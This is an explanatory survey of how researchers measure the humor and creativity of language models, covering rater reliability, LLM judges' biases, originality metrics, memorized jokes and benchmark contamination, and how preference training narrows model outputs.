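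Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, reviewed 82 papers and noticed the same split. Studies that compare a model's text with text on the web tend to find that larger models are more original, while studies that compare a model's answers with one another tend to find that larger models are less diverse. The paper defines the creativity of an answer as its novelty multiplied by its quality. Suppose two models give answers with a novelty of 0.5, but one answer has a quality of 0.4 and the other 0.8. Their creativity scores are 0.2 and 0.4, so the second model scores twice as high only because its answer is of higher quality.

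If creativity is defined to include quality, it can't be fully separated from capability, which also includes quality. Controlling for capability would therefore remove some of the creativity too. This overlap strengthens the case for using creative tasks to measure capability, but it weakens any claim that they measure originality.

Wang and colleagues also ranked 26 openly available models using unusual prompts and using common ones. The ranking from unusual prompts was closer to LM Arena's creative-writing votes, which they take as support for their definition. But those votes track general capability very closely, so unusual prompts may just be better at distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones.

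Studies still disagree about brainstorming. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on eight tasks and scored their answers for quality, novelty and diversity. The largest models led smaller open ones by about 15% in creative writing and logical reasoning, but had no significant advantage in divergent thinking, which included the DAT and unusual uses for objects. In AGC-Bench, by contrast, brainstorming scores rose and fell with scores in the other five domains, even though the two projects share several tests.

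The choice of scores probably explains much of this. In CreativityPrism, novelty correlated weakly or negatively with other measures. Hou and colleagues point out that random words would look very creative if nobody checked their quality. A weak model can therefore raise its novelty score by making mistakes, which hides the advantage of a stronger one. CreativityPrism also covers far fewer models and tasks, so its correlations are less certain. But AGC-Bench shows only that stronger models do better on brainstorming tests under the scoring methods the tests' inventors chose, not that they have more original ideas.

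Most joke tests resemble the benchmarks whose scores track general capability, since a person reads one joke from each model and picks the funnier. If jokes worked like other creative writing on LM Arena, votes on them would easily separate strong models from weak ones. In MWAHAHA, however, a plain, cheaper model tied with a system built on stronger models. Either humor is an exception within creative writing, or the voters disagreed too much for the difference to show.

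## Whether funniness and originality can be rated reliably

One person's rating of one joke is a poor guide to how funny others will find it, but averages over many people and many jokes can be reliable. Language models are weaker judges because they share biases that people lack, and averaging several models' ratings doesn't remove them.

### How noise hides a correlation

As in the studies of students' captions, the more of the variation in ratings is random error, the less reliable the ratings are and the lower their correlations with anything else. If the other measure, such as a capability index, contains no error of its own, the formula used for those studies reduces to

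observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

Suppose the true correlation between models' funniness and their general capability is 0.7, and the funniness ratings have a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation will be about 0.7 × √0.5, or 0.495. A researcher who didn't correct for the unreliable ratings would conclude that funniness and capability share about a quarter of their variation, when they actually share about half.

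Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability corrects for unreliable ratings, but only if the researcher knows the reliability. An observed correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.56 if the reliability is 0.8, and 0.91 if it is 0.3. The correction also assumes that rating errors are random. If every judge prefers longer jokes, and stronger models write longer jokes, this shared bias raises the correlation, and the judges' close agreement makes it hard to notice.

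Collecting more ratings is safer than correcting afterwards. Raters differ in their moods and quirks, so these tend to cancel out, while the qualities that everyone responds to remain. If any two raters' scores correlate at *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The table shows what this does to a true correlation of 0.7 when two raters correlate at only 0.3.

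| Raters per joke | Reliability of their average | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Comparing models also takes many jokes from each one, because the same model writes good and bad ones. When Sakabe and colleagues tested three models at Oogiri, the Japanese game of funny replies, each model answered 200 prompts. The ratings varied far more from reply to reply than from model to model. That spread implies a reliability of roughly 0.9 for the models' average scores, but it would have been about 0.3 with ten prompts each. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three models, but it shows why a handful of jokes can't rank models.

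### Crowds and a cartoon editor

The largest collection of humor ratings comes from *The New Yorker*'s caption contest. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) presents more than 250 million ratings of 2.2 million captions from 365 contests. Visitors to the contest's website rate captions as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). The average caption scores 1.21, while the top ten in each contest average 1.82. The site shows promising captions more often, so the top 5% receive about 820 ratings each and the bottom half about 85.

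An average of 820 ratings has little random error. Scores between 1 and 3 have a standard deviation of at most 1, so the standard error of the average is at most 1/√820, or about 0.035 points. That is far smaller than the gap between the best captions and ordinary ones, but it could still change the order of captions with nearly equal scores.

Individual members of a crowd are much less reliable than the crowd as a whole. Zhang and colleagues showed paid online workers a top-ten caption and one ranked around 1,000th for the same cartoon, and the workers chose the top-ten caption only 61% of the time. When asked to compare groups of ten captions from each level, the workers picked the higher-ranked group as funnier 57.5% of the time, while a former cartoon editor of *The New Yorker* picked it 94% of the time. The editor may have remembered some of the winners, but one experienced person evidently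 can predict a crowd's ratings better than most of its members can.

The workers and the editor also compared human captions from the top ten with captions by Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of 2024. The workers preferred Claude's captions 34% of the time, while the editor preferred them 1.6% of the time. This looks like a large difference in taste between ordinary readers and an expert. The editor complained that the model's captions were wordy, which may bother ordinary readers less.

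However, noise alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose the workers shared the editor's tastes but often clicked at random. They would score 57.5% on the ranking test, instead of 94%, if they answered randomly about 83% of the time. They would then choose Claude's captions in 0.17 × 1.6% + 0.83 × 50% of comparisons, or about 42%, which is more than the 34% observed. To show that two audiences have different tastes, researchers have to show that each audience agrees with itself more than with the other.

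### What choosing the raters does

In *JEST* (Joke Evaluation by Skilled Testers), Toplyn and Amir tried to get reliable ratings from a few experts. Their benchmark consists of 80 two-sentence texts. In most of them, the second sentence is a punchline from Toplyn's program Witscript. For example, after a remark that couples who laugh together stay together, Witscript added, "Unless the laughter is because one of them just fell off the roof." In the rest, ChatGPT continued the first sentence seriously, to provide unfunny examples.

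Seven professional television joke writers, with more than 120 years of combined experience, rated each text from 0 to 3 for how funny they thought typical American adults would find it. Some were far harsher than others, with average ratings ranging from 0.35 to 1.74. Their rankings of the texts correlated at 0.50 on average.

For the final benchmark, Toplyn and Amir kept only the three writers who had spread their ratings most evenly across the scale. Their combined ratings had a reliability of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for all seven writers. Adding raters usually increases reliability, but these three writers' ratings were unusually similar, with an average correlation of 0.72.

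The averaging formula gives an idea of how much the choice matters. Working backwards from 0.82 for seven writers, the reliability of a single writer's ratings is about 0.39. Three writers picked at random should then reach

3 × 0.39/(1 + 2 × 0.39) = 0.66.

Choosing the raters therefore raised the agreement figure from an expected 0.66 to 0.87. Some of the improvement is probably real, because a writer who gives nearly everything a zero reveals little about which jokes are better. But Toplyn and Amir chose the three writers and calculated their agreement from the same 80 texts, so any chance agreement on those texts also raises the figure. The same three writers would have to rate new texts to show how much of the improvement is real.

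Using only the three chosen writers' ratings instead of all seven raters' hardly changed the order of the texts. The two sets of average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.95, although the three writers contributed to both. The choice affected the overall level much more, with the three calling 35% of the texts very funny by majority vote, compared with 18% for the full panel. Toplyn and Amir wanted generous ratings because they expect companies to use the benchmark for chatbots that react to people's jokes, but a researcher who wants to know how often a model is funny would get too high a figure.

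The texts also made agreement easier. Toplyn and Amir selected them to cover the whole scale, and raters can easily tell that a serious remark about school lunches isn't a joke. If the variance in funniness were a quarter as large and the raters made errors of the same size, the reliability would fall from 0.87 to about 0.63. Jokes by the best current models probably vary less in funniness than a mixture of jokes and serious remarks, so the same panel would rank them less reliably.

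### Knowing that a machine wrote it

Raters might also mark down a joke because they know a machine wrote it. Toplyn and Amir prevented this by not telling the writers where the texts came from. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* used the same precaution for short stories. People gave human stories 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and models' stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

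Hiding the source of the jokes keeps this bias out of the ratings but doesn't measure its size. An experimenter could measure it by giving two groups the same jokes and telling only one group that a machine wrote them. LaughBench has no such comparison, and its author knew the source of every joke, so the size of any bias in its results is unknown.

### Language models as judges

Language models can rate thousands of jokes cheaply, but their ratings often differ from people's. In the Oogiri study, Sakabe and colleagues gave the three models the same replies and instructions as the human raters. The rank correlation with people's funniness ratings was 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4. Noise in the human ratings can't account for correlations this low. Even if those ratings had a reliability of only 0.5, correcting for it would raise Claude's correlation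 to 0.38.

The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, show where the models went wrong.

| Reply | People | GPT-4.1 as judge | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 | 2.83 |
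| GPT-4.1, serious answer | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Joke from another prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

The models rated the serious answers as unfunny, but their ratings barely distinguished the best human replies from the worst. They also gave generous ratings to jokes unrelated to the prompt, which people found the least funny of all. Sakabe and colleagues found that the models' funniness ratings correlated most strongly with how novel a reply seemed, while people's correlated most strongly with how relatable it was. This may explain the generous ratings for unrelated jokes, since they are novel.

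Yet all three judges, including Claude, ranked the models in the same order as people did, with Gemini first and Claude last. Some of the gaps are tiny, and with only three models the match could be luck. But it is plausible, because a judge's mistakes on single jokes can cancel out over 200 prompts if they don't favor one model over another. The judges' averages are much less useful for comparing models with people, since GPT-4.1 and Claude rated every model's replies above the best human ones.

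Models did much better on JEST. GPT-5.1's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the experts' ratings, and most other models in the GPT-5 family scored about 0.7 or higher. The smallest, GPT-5-nano, scored only 0.52. More capable models didn't always score higher, since GPT-5-pro scored 0.66. Toplyn and Amir suggest that GPT-5-pro may "overthink the joke", though its confidence interval overlaps with those of the top models.

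These newer models may be better judges, but JEST is also an easier test. Its unfunny texts are serious remarks, which even the Oogiri judges could identify, and it contains no irrelevant jokes. The correlation among the jokes alone would show whether the models can tell good jokes from mediocre ones. In the Oogiri study, GPT-4.1's ratings of the most popular human replies had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.03).

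### Models that agree with each other

In the *Cards Against Humanity* experiment by Fettach and colleagues, models agreed with one another more often than with human players, which is further evidence that models share preferences. But when each model played every round twice, with the cards in a different order, it made the same choice only 50% to 63% of the time. Random variation explains some of this, but card position also mattered. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 favored the third card and Grok 4 favored the last.

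The experiment had only one human player per round, but its data suggest a limit on how often two people would agree. For any set of cards, the best possible guess is the card that players choose most often, and two players can't agree more often than that guess is right. The researchers' best predictor, trained on other players' choices, was right about 20% of the time. If no predictor could do much better, two people would agree at most about 20% of the time, and the models, which matched players 13% to 18% of the time, would be close to human performance. This wouldn't explain the models' agreement with one another.

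The researchers also compared players by gender, race, political views and other traits to check whether the models shared the tastes of a particular group. They found no group whose tastes the models clearly matched better, but with only 824 identifiable players, they could have missed moderate differences.

Shared preferences limit what a panel of models can do. If each of *k* judges correlates at *r* with people and at *s* with the other judges, their average correlates with people at

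*r* × √(*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*s*)).

The Oogiri judges averaged 0.22. If they correlated with one another at 0.6, a panel of three would reach 0.26, and no number of similar judges could get past 0.28. Adding human raters would help more than adding similar judges, because their errors are different.

### Agreement on stories and shower thoughts

Agreement between LLM judges depends heavily on the task. Beaty and colleagues used three LLM judges to score many of the tests in AGC-Bench, with two judges scoring each answer. The rank correlation between judges ranged from 0.30 on the humorous "shower thoughts" to 0.88 on the stories from EQ-Bench. Averaging two judges' scores would give a reliability of about 0.46 for a single shower thought and 0.94 for a story. All three pairs of judges had low agreement on the same tests, so the researchers attribute the disagreement to ambiguous tasks rather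 than to one bad judge.

The judges may share a bias toward writing by language models, so their high agreement doesn't show that the story scores are correct. Beaty and colleagues trained another model to imitate the panel and had it rate answers to the five tasks that both people and models had completed. Under the standard prompt, it gave models an average of 33.5 points out of 50 and people 22.1. Its training data consisted entirely of models' answers and other models' ratings. With a second prompt, which included a warning about this bias and the source of each answer, the gap narrowed from 11.4 points to 7.4.

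Some of the gap may reflect better ideas from the models rather than bias. Polished wording seems to explain little of it. When the researchers had 50 answers rewritten in the other group's style with the ideas unchanged, the average score moved by about half a point. People had also rated a separate set of 718 short stories, which gives clearer evidence of bias. They gave human stories 2.93 out of 5 and GPT-4's stories 2.94, but the trained judge rated GPT-4's stories half a point higher.

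A judge biased toward AI writing may still leave the ranking of models intact, but one that gives every story full marks can't rank them, and its scores can't correlate with capability. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, a judge gave a perfect 5 for creativity to all 100 stories by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its ratings of human stories did vary, but its scores for surprise had essentially no relation to people's (rank correlation 0.01).

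### Formulas for originality

Researchers sometimes avoid judges by calculating originality from the text itself. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three such methods with an LLM judge. The Creativity Index measures how little a text overlaps with text on the web. Perplexity measures how unexpected its words are to a language model. The third method counts repeated grammatical patterns, called syntactic templates, on the assumption that more original writing has fewer of them.

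The researchers tested each method on film plots, solutions to practical problems and research papers, using examples already sorted into creative and uncreative. The methods often disagreed. The Creativity Index clearly separated creative plots (0.72) from uncreative ones (0.53), but scored unconventional solutions 0.76 and conventional ones 0.75. Perplexity was slightly higher for the uncreative plots, when it should have been higher for the creative ones. An idea can be more or less original than the words used to express it.

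The way Lu and colleagues sorted their examples into creative and uncreative is also part of the problem. They counted every plot by a person as creative and every plot by a language model as uncreative, so a method could succeed by detecting machine writing. They counted a research paper as creative if a conference had accepted it. When annotators picked the more creative of two examples, they agreed with these labels 73% of the time.

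The LLM judge was consistent across three repeated evaluations only 40% of the time. It contradicted itself on about a fifth of the solutions when the question changed from whether a solution was conventional to whether it was unconventional. With a fixed cutoff for creativity, it accepted only 3 of 300 plots, so it was right 51% of the time.

That last figure makes the judge look worse than it was. It gave human plots an average score of 2.69 and machine plots 2.02. Given how widely the scores varied, it would rate a random human plot above a random machine plot about three times in four. Applying the cutoff discarded most of that information. The result also shows that LLM judges don't always favor machine writing. The human plots here came from published films, whereas the human stories that the other judge marked down came from Reddit.

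### Better ways to judge jokes

Without an agreed test, people can argue about a model's humor indefinitely. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in 2026, recalled a company chat channel with a version of Claude trained to "solve humor". Colleagues said they had solved it, and Coxon replied that they clearly hadn't (Landymore, 2026, *Eggheads at Anthropic Said They Used Claude to "Solve" Humor*). The anecdote doesn't include a definition of a solution. Both sides could have been right if the colleagues meant that Claude made them laugh and Coxon meant that it couldn't match a good comedian.

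Scoring only objective elements, as HumorBench's grader does, gives the most consistent results, but it does so by measuring comprehension instead of funniness.

Calibration keeps the original question and corrects for strict and lenient judges. Beaty and colleagues assumed that the chance of judge *j* giving an answer at least a certain score is

1/(1 + e^(−*a*ⱼ(*q* − *b*ⱼ))),

where *q* is the answer's quality, *b*ⱼ is how strict the judge is about that score, and *a*ⱼ is how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad. They estimated a typical strictness of −0.90 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.04 for Gemini 3 Flash. With *a*ⱼ set to 1, an answer of average quality would reach the score 71% of the time with the first judge and 49% with the second. Calibration matters most when different judges mark different models. In AGC-Bench it changed little, since the rankings before and after had a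 correlation of 0.95. It also can't detect a preference that every judge shares.

Expert panels are a good choice for predicting what a known audience will like. The former cartoon editor predicted readers' favorites far better than individual workers did. But experts are expensive, their strictness varies, and they are guessing at other people's reactions. Nobody has performed the JEST texts for an audience to check the writers' predictions.

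Laughter from a live audience would be a direct check on ratings of funniness. Toplyn and Amir considered it the best measure for their benchmark but ruled it out because each text would need several performers and many audiences of hundreds of people. Audience members also influence one another's laughter, so their reactions aren't independent ratings. Recordings of stand-up comedy can't replace live tests because comedians mostly perform jokes they expect to work. Live tests are therefore better suited to a final comparison between a few joke writers than to ranking 80 models.

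Pairwise votes are the most practical way to compare many models. Harsh and generous voters can both say which of two jokes is funnier, and nobody can give both jokes full marks. But voters shouldn't see earlier results. Sakabe and colleagues took some of their Oogiri replies from a website that shows running totals, where early or already popular replies may attract extra votes. Other replies came from a site that hides the totals until voting ends.

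Noisy ratings mainly increase the number of votes needed to compare models. If people prefer one model's jokes 60% of the time, it takes about 100 votes to distinguish this preference from a tie. If half the voters choose at random, the preference shrinks to 55%, and it takes about 400 votes. Establishing a 50-point lead over the plain baseline in MWAHAHA would take about 200 direct votes. Since random votes don't reverse the order of the models, a larger vote could still show whether stronger models are funnier.

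## Whether models invent or remember

Nearly all the jokes ChatGPT told in early 2023 were old. Newer models can write puns about almost any subject, but researchers seldom check whether the puns are new. Checking matters both for judging a model's wit and for comparing models, because larger models can remember more.

Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in training data, is a problem for every kind of benchmark, but humor tests are especially vulnerable. People repeat jokes freely, seldom credit the author and often change a few words. Tikhonov and Ivanov had to keep near-identical Reddit jokes from ending up in both their training and test data. An old joke also sounds new to anyone who hasn't heard it, so a high rating doesn't show that the model made the joke up.

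How much a leak helps depends on the task. A model that remembers the finalists of *The New Yorker*'s caption contest can pick them out without understanding them, but memory is less help in explaining them. Narad and colleagues took many of HumorBench's captions from public datasets, but they test models on explanations, which are probably rarer online than the jokes. *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, which tested explanations of 600 jokes, concludes that models had probably seen most of the jokes before. The researchers searched for existing explanations of a sample of the jokes and found few.

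Test material that leaks into training data can create a correlation between humor scores and general capability. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, researchers added varying numbers of copies of a mathematics test to web text and trained small models on it. Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size because the models had memorized the test.

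Suppose a model recalls a share *m* of the answers on a leaked joke quiz and works out a share *s* of the rest. Then

score = *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*.

If two models can each work out half of the unfamiliar jokes, but the smaller one recalls 10% of the answers and the larger one 60%, they will score 55% and 80%. The larger model will seem to understand jokes much better, although it has only memorized more answers. The experiment tested models far smaller than today's on mathematics, so it can't show how large this effect is for jokes.

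### The same 25 jokes

Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, using ten differently worded requests and starting a new conversation each time. They received 1,008 jokes. Removing exact duplicates left 348, but many of these differed only in an opening phrase or in formatting. Twenty-five jokes accounted for 917 of the 1,008, or 91%. The most common, about a scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field", came up 140 times. An ordinary web search found all 25 in the same wording.

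Only the web search shows that ChatGPT was copying. A comedian can tell the same original joke every night, so repetition isn't proof of copying, and a model's repetition can come more from post-training than from memory. A bare request for "a joke" also invites a famous one. When Jentzsch and Kersting asked instead for a joke about machine learning, ChatGPT wrote one about an algorithm that crossed the road to get to the other side of the training data.

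Later models write more varied jokes. *What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true?* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on puns like the one in its title, whose answer is "dogma". The answer must begin with the subject of the question but be an unrelated word. OpenAI's o3-mini, given five examples and asked for 50 new puns, wrote only valid ones, but just 38% of its subjects and 52% of its answers were distinct. Of the puns people wrote, 93% were valid, and 82% of the subjects and 95% of the answers were distinct. Some of the gap in variety may come from comparing many people with one model.

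When the researchers chose the subjects, o3-mini still wrote valid puns 93.5% of the time, compared with 89% for people, so it could make puns about many subjects it hadn't chosen. The researchers measured whether these puns were valid and varied, but they didn't measure whether the puns already existed.

There is less evidence about how original the leading models of 2026 are, because Anthropic didn't explain how it checked that Claude Mythos Preview's puns were new.

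### Copies, templates and new ideas

A model's joke can be unoriginal because the model copied the whole joke or because it put new words into a known template. If it did neither, it may have found a new comic idea. Checking for each possibility requires a different search.

| What the model did | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied a joke | The math book was sad because it had too many problems. | Search for the wording, then for paraphrases. |
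| Filled a template | The physics book was sad because it had so many problems. | Replace the topic words with blanks and search for what remains. |
| Found a new comic idea | A cartographer's marriage failed because of "too much projection", if nobody had made that connection before. | Search for any joke that makes the same connection, however it is worded. |

The first two examples come from ChatGPT's answers to Jentzsch and Kersting, and the third is one of the Mythos puns. In the pun, "projection" means both a way of flattening the globe onto a map and attributing one's own feelings to someone else. A search for the exact sentence could show that the model copied it. Finding many other jokes about a professional whose marriage ended over a technical term would suggest a template. An older joke that connected maps and marriage through "projection" would show that the idea wasn't new,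 even if the two jokes shared no other words.

No search can fully settle whether a model invented a joke or remembered it. An older version may have existed only in conversation or on a deleted page. A match doesn't prove copying either, because two writers can think of the same pun. *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) describes a check that compared headlines models had edited to be funny or serious with the original collection. Only a small fraction matched, and most of the matches were simple edits that the models could have produced without copying.

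A line can also be new and still fail as a joke. ChatGPT gave Jentzsch and Kersting a joke about a man who put his money in the blender because he wanted to make time fly. It mixes a joke about cash in a freezer with one about a watch in a blender, and makes no sense. *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for such failures by examining whether a model's recipes are creative, memorized or nonsensical. The researchers compared the ingredients and steps of 20 recipes with 18 web documents per recipe, which took nearly 36,000 judgments. Researchers could check jokes in a similar way by comparing the set-up, the connection and the punchline separately, and asking people whether the whole joke works.

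### People reuse old material too

A defender of the models can reply that human wit is also mostly recombination. Many of the human puns in one standard collection follow stock patterns. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) identified six such patterns, including the one in "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest." Of the 173 test sentences that used one of these patterns, 171 were puns.

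Filling a template can also take skill. People were about twice as successful as the program that wrote "I like my coffee" jokes. *Jokes Aside* (2026) describes a later study in which raters found 27% of human jokes funny and 11% of another program's. The people and the programs used the same template, so most of the difference must come from the words they chose.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who expects a machine to invent jokes from nothing, since people don't do that either. But it doesn't excuse copying, because nobody gets credit for writing the scarecrow joke by reciting it. The fair approach is to run the same originality checks on human and machine jokes, and to judge a joke built on a template by what the writer added.

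### Puns that no longer work

A model that has memorized a pun may still classify the sentence as a pun after a changed word removes the wordplay. Zangari and Marcuzzo started with 200 puns, such as "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon," which works because "dragon" sounds like "drag on". They replaced the key word in four ways, using a synonym ("wyvern"), a synonym of the hidden phrase ("prolong"), nonsense that sounds similar ("brag gone") and a random word ("tick"). None of the new sentences is a pun. They asked seven models, released in 2024 and early 2025, whether each sentence contained a pun.

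GPT-4o did best overall, but it correctly rejected only 33% of the sentences with similar-sounding nonsense and 59% of those with a synonym of the hidden phrase. All the models rejected more than 80% of randomly generated sentences, so they weren't answering yes to everything.

Stock patterns also misled the models. The researchers collected 600 puns that used the six patterns and 600 sentences that used the same patterns without a pun, such as "I used to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic." The published scores imply that GPT-4o mistook about 22% of the pun-free sentences for puns, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 about 43%.

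These mistakes don't prove that the models remembered the original puns. A model might treat "brag gone" as a misspelling and repair it, as a generous human reader might. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that models repair the puns and that their training makes them too likely to agree that a joke is present. They acknowledge that the models had probably seen many of the originals, and that the study couldn't fully separate the effect of this exposure from the others.

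Cocchieri and colleagues came closer to separating invention from memory, because they wrote their own puns. To check that the puns were new, they searched the web for each one and had a model read the top ten results. They removed 20 that already existed, then broke each of the remaining 350 by changing its subject. For example, "What do you call a van that draws maps? Cartographer" doesn't work, because the original asked about a car and "cartographer" starts with "car". The best reasoning model in the study, o3-mini, rejected 4.7% of the broken puns, while people rejected 91%.

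Memorized jokes can't explain much of that failure if the originals were new. The models more likely treated any question starting with "What do you call…" as a joke, or went along with whatever they were asked to explain. Altered puns therefore test whether a model can recognize what makes a pun work, but they are a poor test of whether it has memorized the original.

The results also complicate the link with capability. Of the nine models, o3-mini was the best at explaining real puns but nearly the worst at rejecting broken ones. The tiny Phi-3.5 was the worst at explaining and the best at rejecting, perhaps because it often answered that a sentence wasn't a pun. The rank correlation between the two skills was about −0.2, too weak to indicate a relationship in so small a group. A pun test can therefore rank models very differently depending on whether it includes sentences that aren't puns.

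### A high creativity score without creativity

The evidence that training data contain answers to the Alternate Uses Task (AUT) is less direct than later papers suggest. It goes back to *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (Stevenson, Smal and colleagues, 2022). In that study, GPT-3 seemed to reproduce published answers to the Remote Associates Test and some insight puzzles, not to the AUT. The researchers inferred only that the training data probably contained many creativity tests. Schapiro and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as having observed leakage on the AUT.

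If GPT-3 remembered AUT answers, they didn't help it much. Judges who didn't know the source of each answer rated its uses for a book, a fork and a tin can as less original than those of 42 students, though more useful. The risk that models remember answers has probably grown since then, because researchers keep publishing results for the same objects. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) describes a test with sixteen common objects from earlier studies, including one from 1960.

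The Divergent Association Task (DAT), which asks for ten unrelated nouns, has a different weakness. A program such as Schapiro and colleagues' algorithm can get an excellent score without having learned any answers.

1. Choose a random word from a list of about 42,000 English nouns.
2. For every other noun on the list, calculate its average similarity to the words chosen so far.
3. Add the noun with the lowest average.
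4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are ten words.

Suppose the program has chosen "cat" and "thimble". With the invented similarities from the earlier DAT example, "dog" has an average similarity to them of (0.80 + 0.15)/2, or 0.475, and "justice" has (0.10 + 0.04)/2, or 0.07. The program picks "justice" if no other noun has a lower average.

Over 120 runs, the algorithm averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for 55 language models and 78.4 for people. The comparison with people is rough, because their scores came from one measure of word similarity and the others averaged three. Stevenson and colleagues argue that the process behind an answer matters and that brute force isn't creative, so by their standard the algorithm isn't creative.

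The algorithm proves that a high DAT score doesn't require creativity, but it doesn't show how language models get high scores. It calculates word similarities directly, as the scoring program does, whereas a language model has to produce its list without access to those calculations.

Repeated answers offer some clues about whether a model relies on a memorized list. Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B used only 13 different words in 40 answers, but still averaged 84.0, above the human mean. That looks very much like a stock list, though not necessarily a memorized one. GPT-5.4, the top scorer, included "quasar" in 39 of 40 answers but used 98 different words in all, so it has favorite words but no single fixed list. However models produce their answers, their DAT scores still predicted the quality of their creative writing better than rival tests did.

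### How well the defenses work

Keeping test prompts unpublished is the simplest defense, and it works best when the answer depends closely on the prompt. A model can't have read a published list of uses for an object that no researcher has tried before, so replacing the brick in the AUT with such an object would be an easy way to improve the test. An unpublished prompt is less effective for jokes, because the model can still answer with an old one. The protection also ends once the researchers publish the test.

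Jokes about recent news are harder to copy, so the MWAHAHA contest used headlines as well as unusual word pairs. According to *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), which describes one of the entries, 275 of the 300 test items in each language had only a headline, and 25 included a word pair.

A model given a fresh headline can't reuse most old jokes, but it can still reuse their templates. The RAGthoven team drew on a collection of existing jokes labeled by their logic and narrative form. *Aba_team at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes filtering the training data for another entry because large joke collections encourage models to memorize templates. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra report that their joke-writing model's rating fell from 1,084 to 653 after they trained it further on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli. Three of the four sample jokes they published open with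 the old formula "Why did the". For a headline about nonalcoholic spirits going "from strength to strength", the model wrote a joke about why the spirit had joined a gym.

Searching for near-copies helps only if the search covers the right material. *HumorPlanSearch* (2025) describes a joke-writing system that discards any joke too similar to one it has already kept, which removed about 18% of its output. This filter reduces repetition but would let through a famous joke the first time the system produced it. The minimum match length also matters. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examines copied passages of at least 50 tokens. The scarecrow joke is 14 words long, so a threshold like that would miss it.

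Paraphrases are even harder to catch. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 and found items equivalent to questions from major reasoning benchmarks. They argue that such contamination is hard to detect and makes improvements on those benchmarks weaker evidence of progress. The problem is probably worse for jokes, since people constantly retell them in their own words.

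Altered items suit tests of comprehension, but they can't show whether a model's joke is original. They also need to be mixed with working jokes, or a model could get full marks by rejecting everything. Comparing old and new puns checks memory more directly. Zangari and Marcuzzo did this with 128 puns they gathered from websites, remembered or wrote themselves. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of puns a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one.

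| Model | Standard collection | Newly assembled puns |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a small model trained on part of the standard collection | 92.5 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.3 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 86.9 |

RoBERTa's result shows how far a score can fall when a model has learned patterns specific to one collection. The larger models' scores fell much less, so they can't have depended on those patterns to the same extent. Their smaller drops may not come from memory, because the new set paired each pun with a rewritten version of the same sentence, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Some puns in the new set also came from websites that may have been in the models' training data. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers would have to write new puns, match them in difficulty with old ones, and test every model on both before publishing the new ones.

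## How training and prompting change the scores

A model that keeps repeating the same joke may be able to produce many others. Post-training can make one safe answer far more likely than the rest, and a different instruction can sometimes elicit the others. A low score for humor or creativity may therefore reflect the model's default answers rather than a lack of ability.

### From a mild preference to a fixed habit

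Much of the narrowing probably comes from preference training, the stage of post-training that teaches a model which answers people like.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. People pick the answer they prefer.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
4. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

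Nothing in these steps rewards variety. Someone rating the scarecrow joke doesn't see that the model has told it to everyone else. If raters find a familiar answer slightly safer or easier to follow, it will win slightly more often, and step 4 can turn that small advantage into near-certainty. In the standard version of this training, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β),

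where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model tells a familiar joke and a strange one equally often, and raters prefer the familiar one 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model used for joke tournaments, that preference corresponds to a difference in reward of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If β is 0.1, the familiar joke becomes e^4.05, or about 58 times, as likely as the strange one. Four raters in ten preferred the strange joke, but the model now tells it less than 2% of the time.

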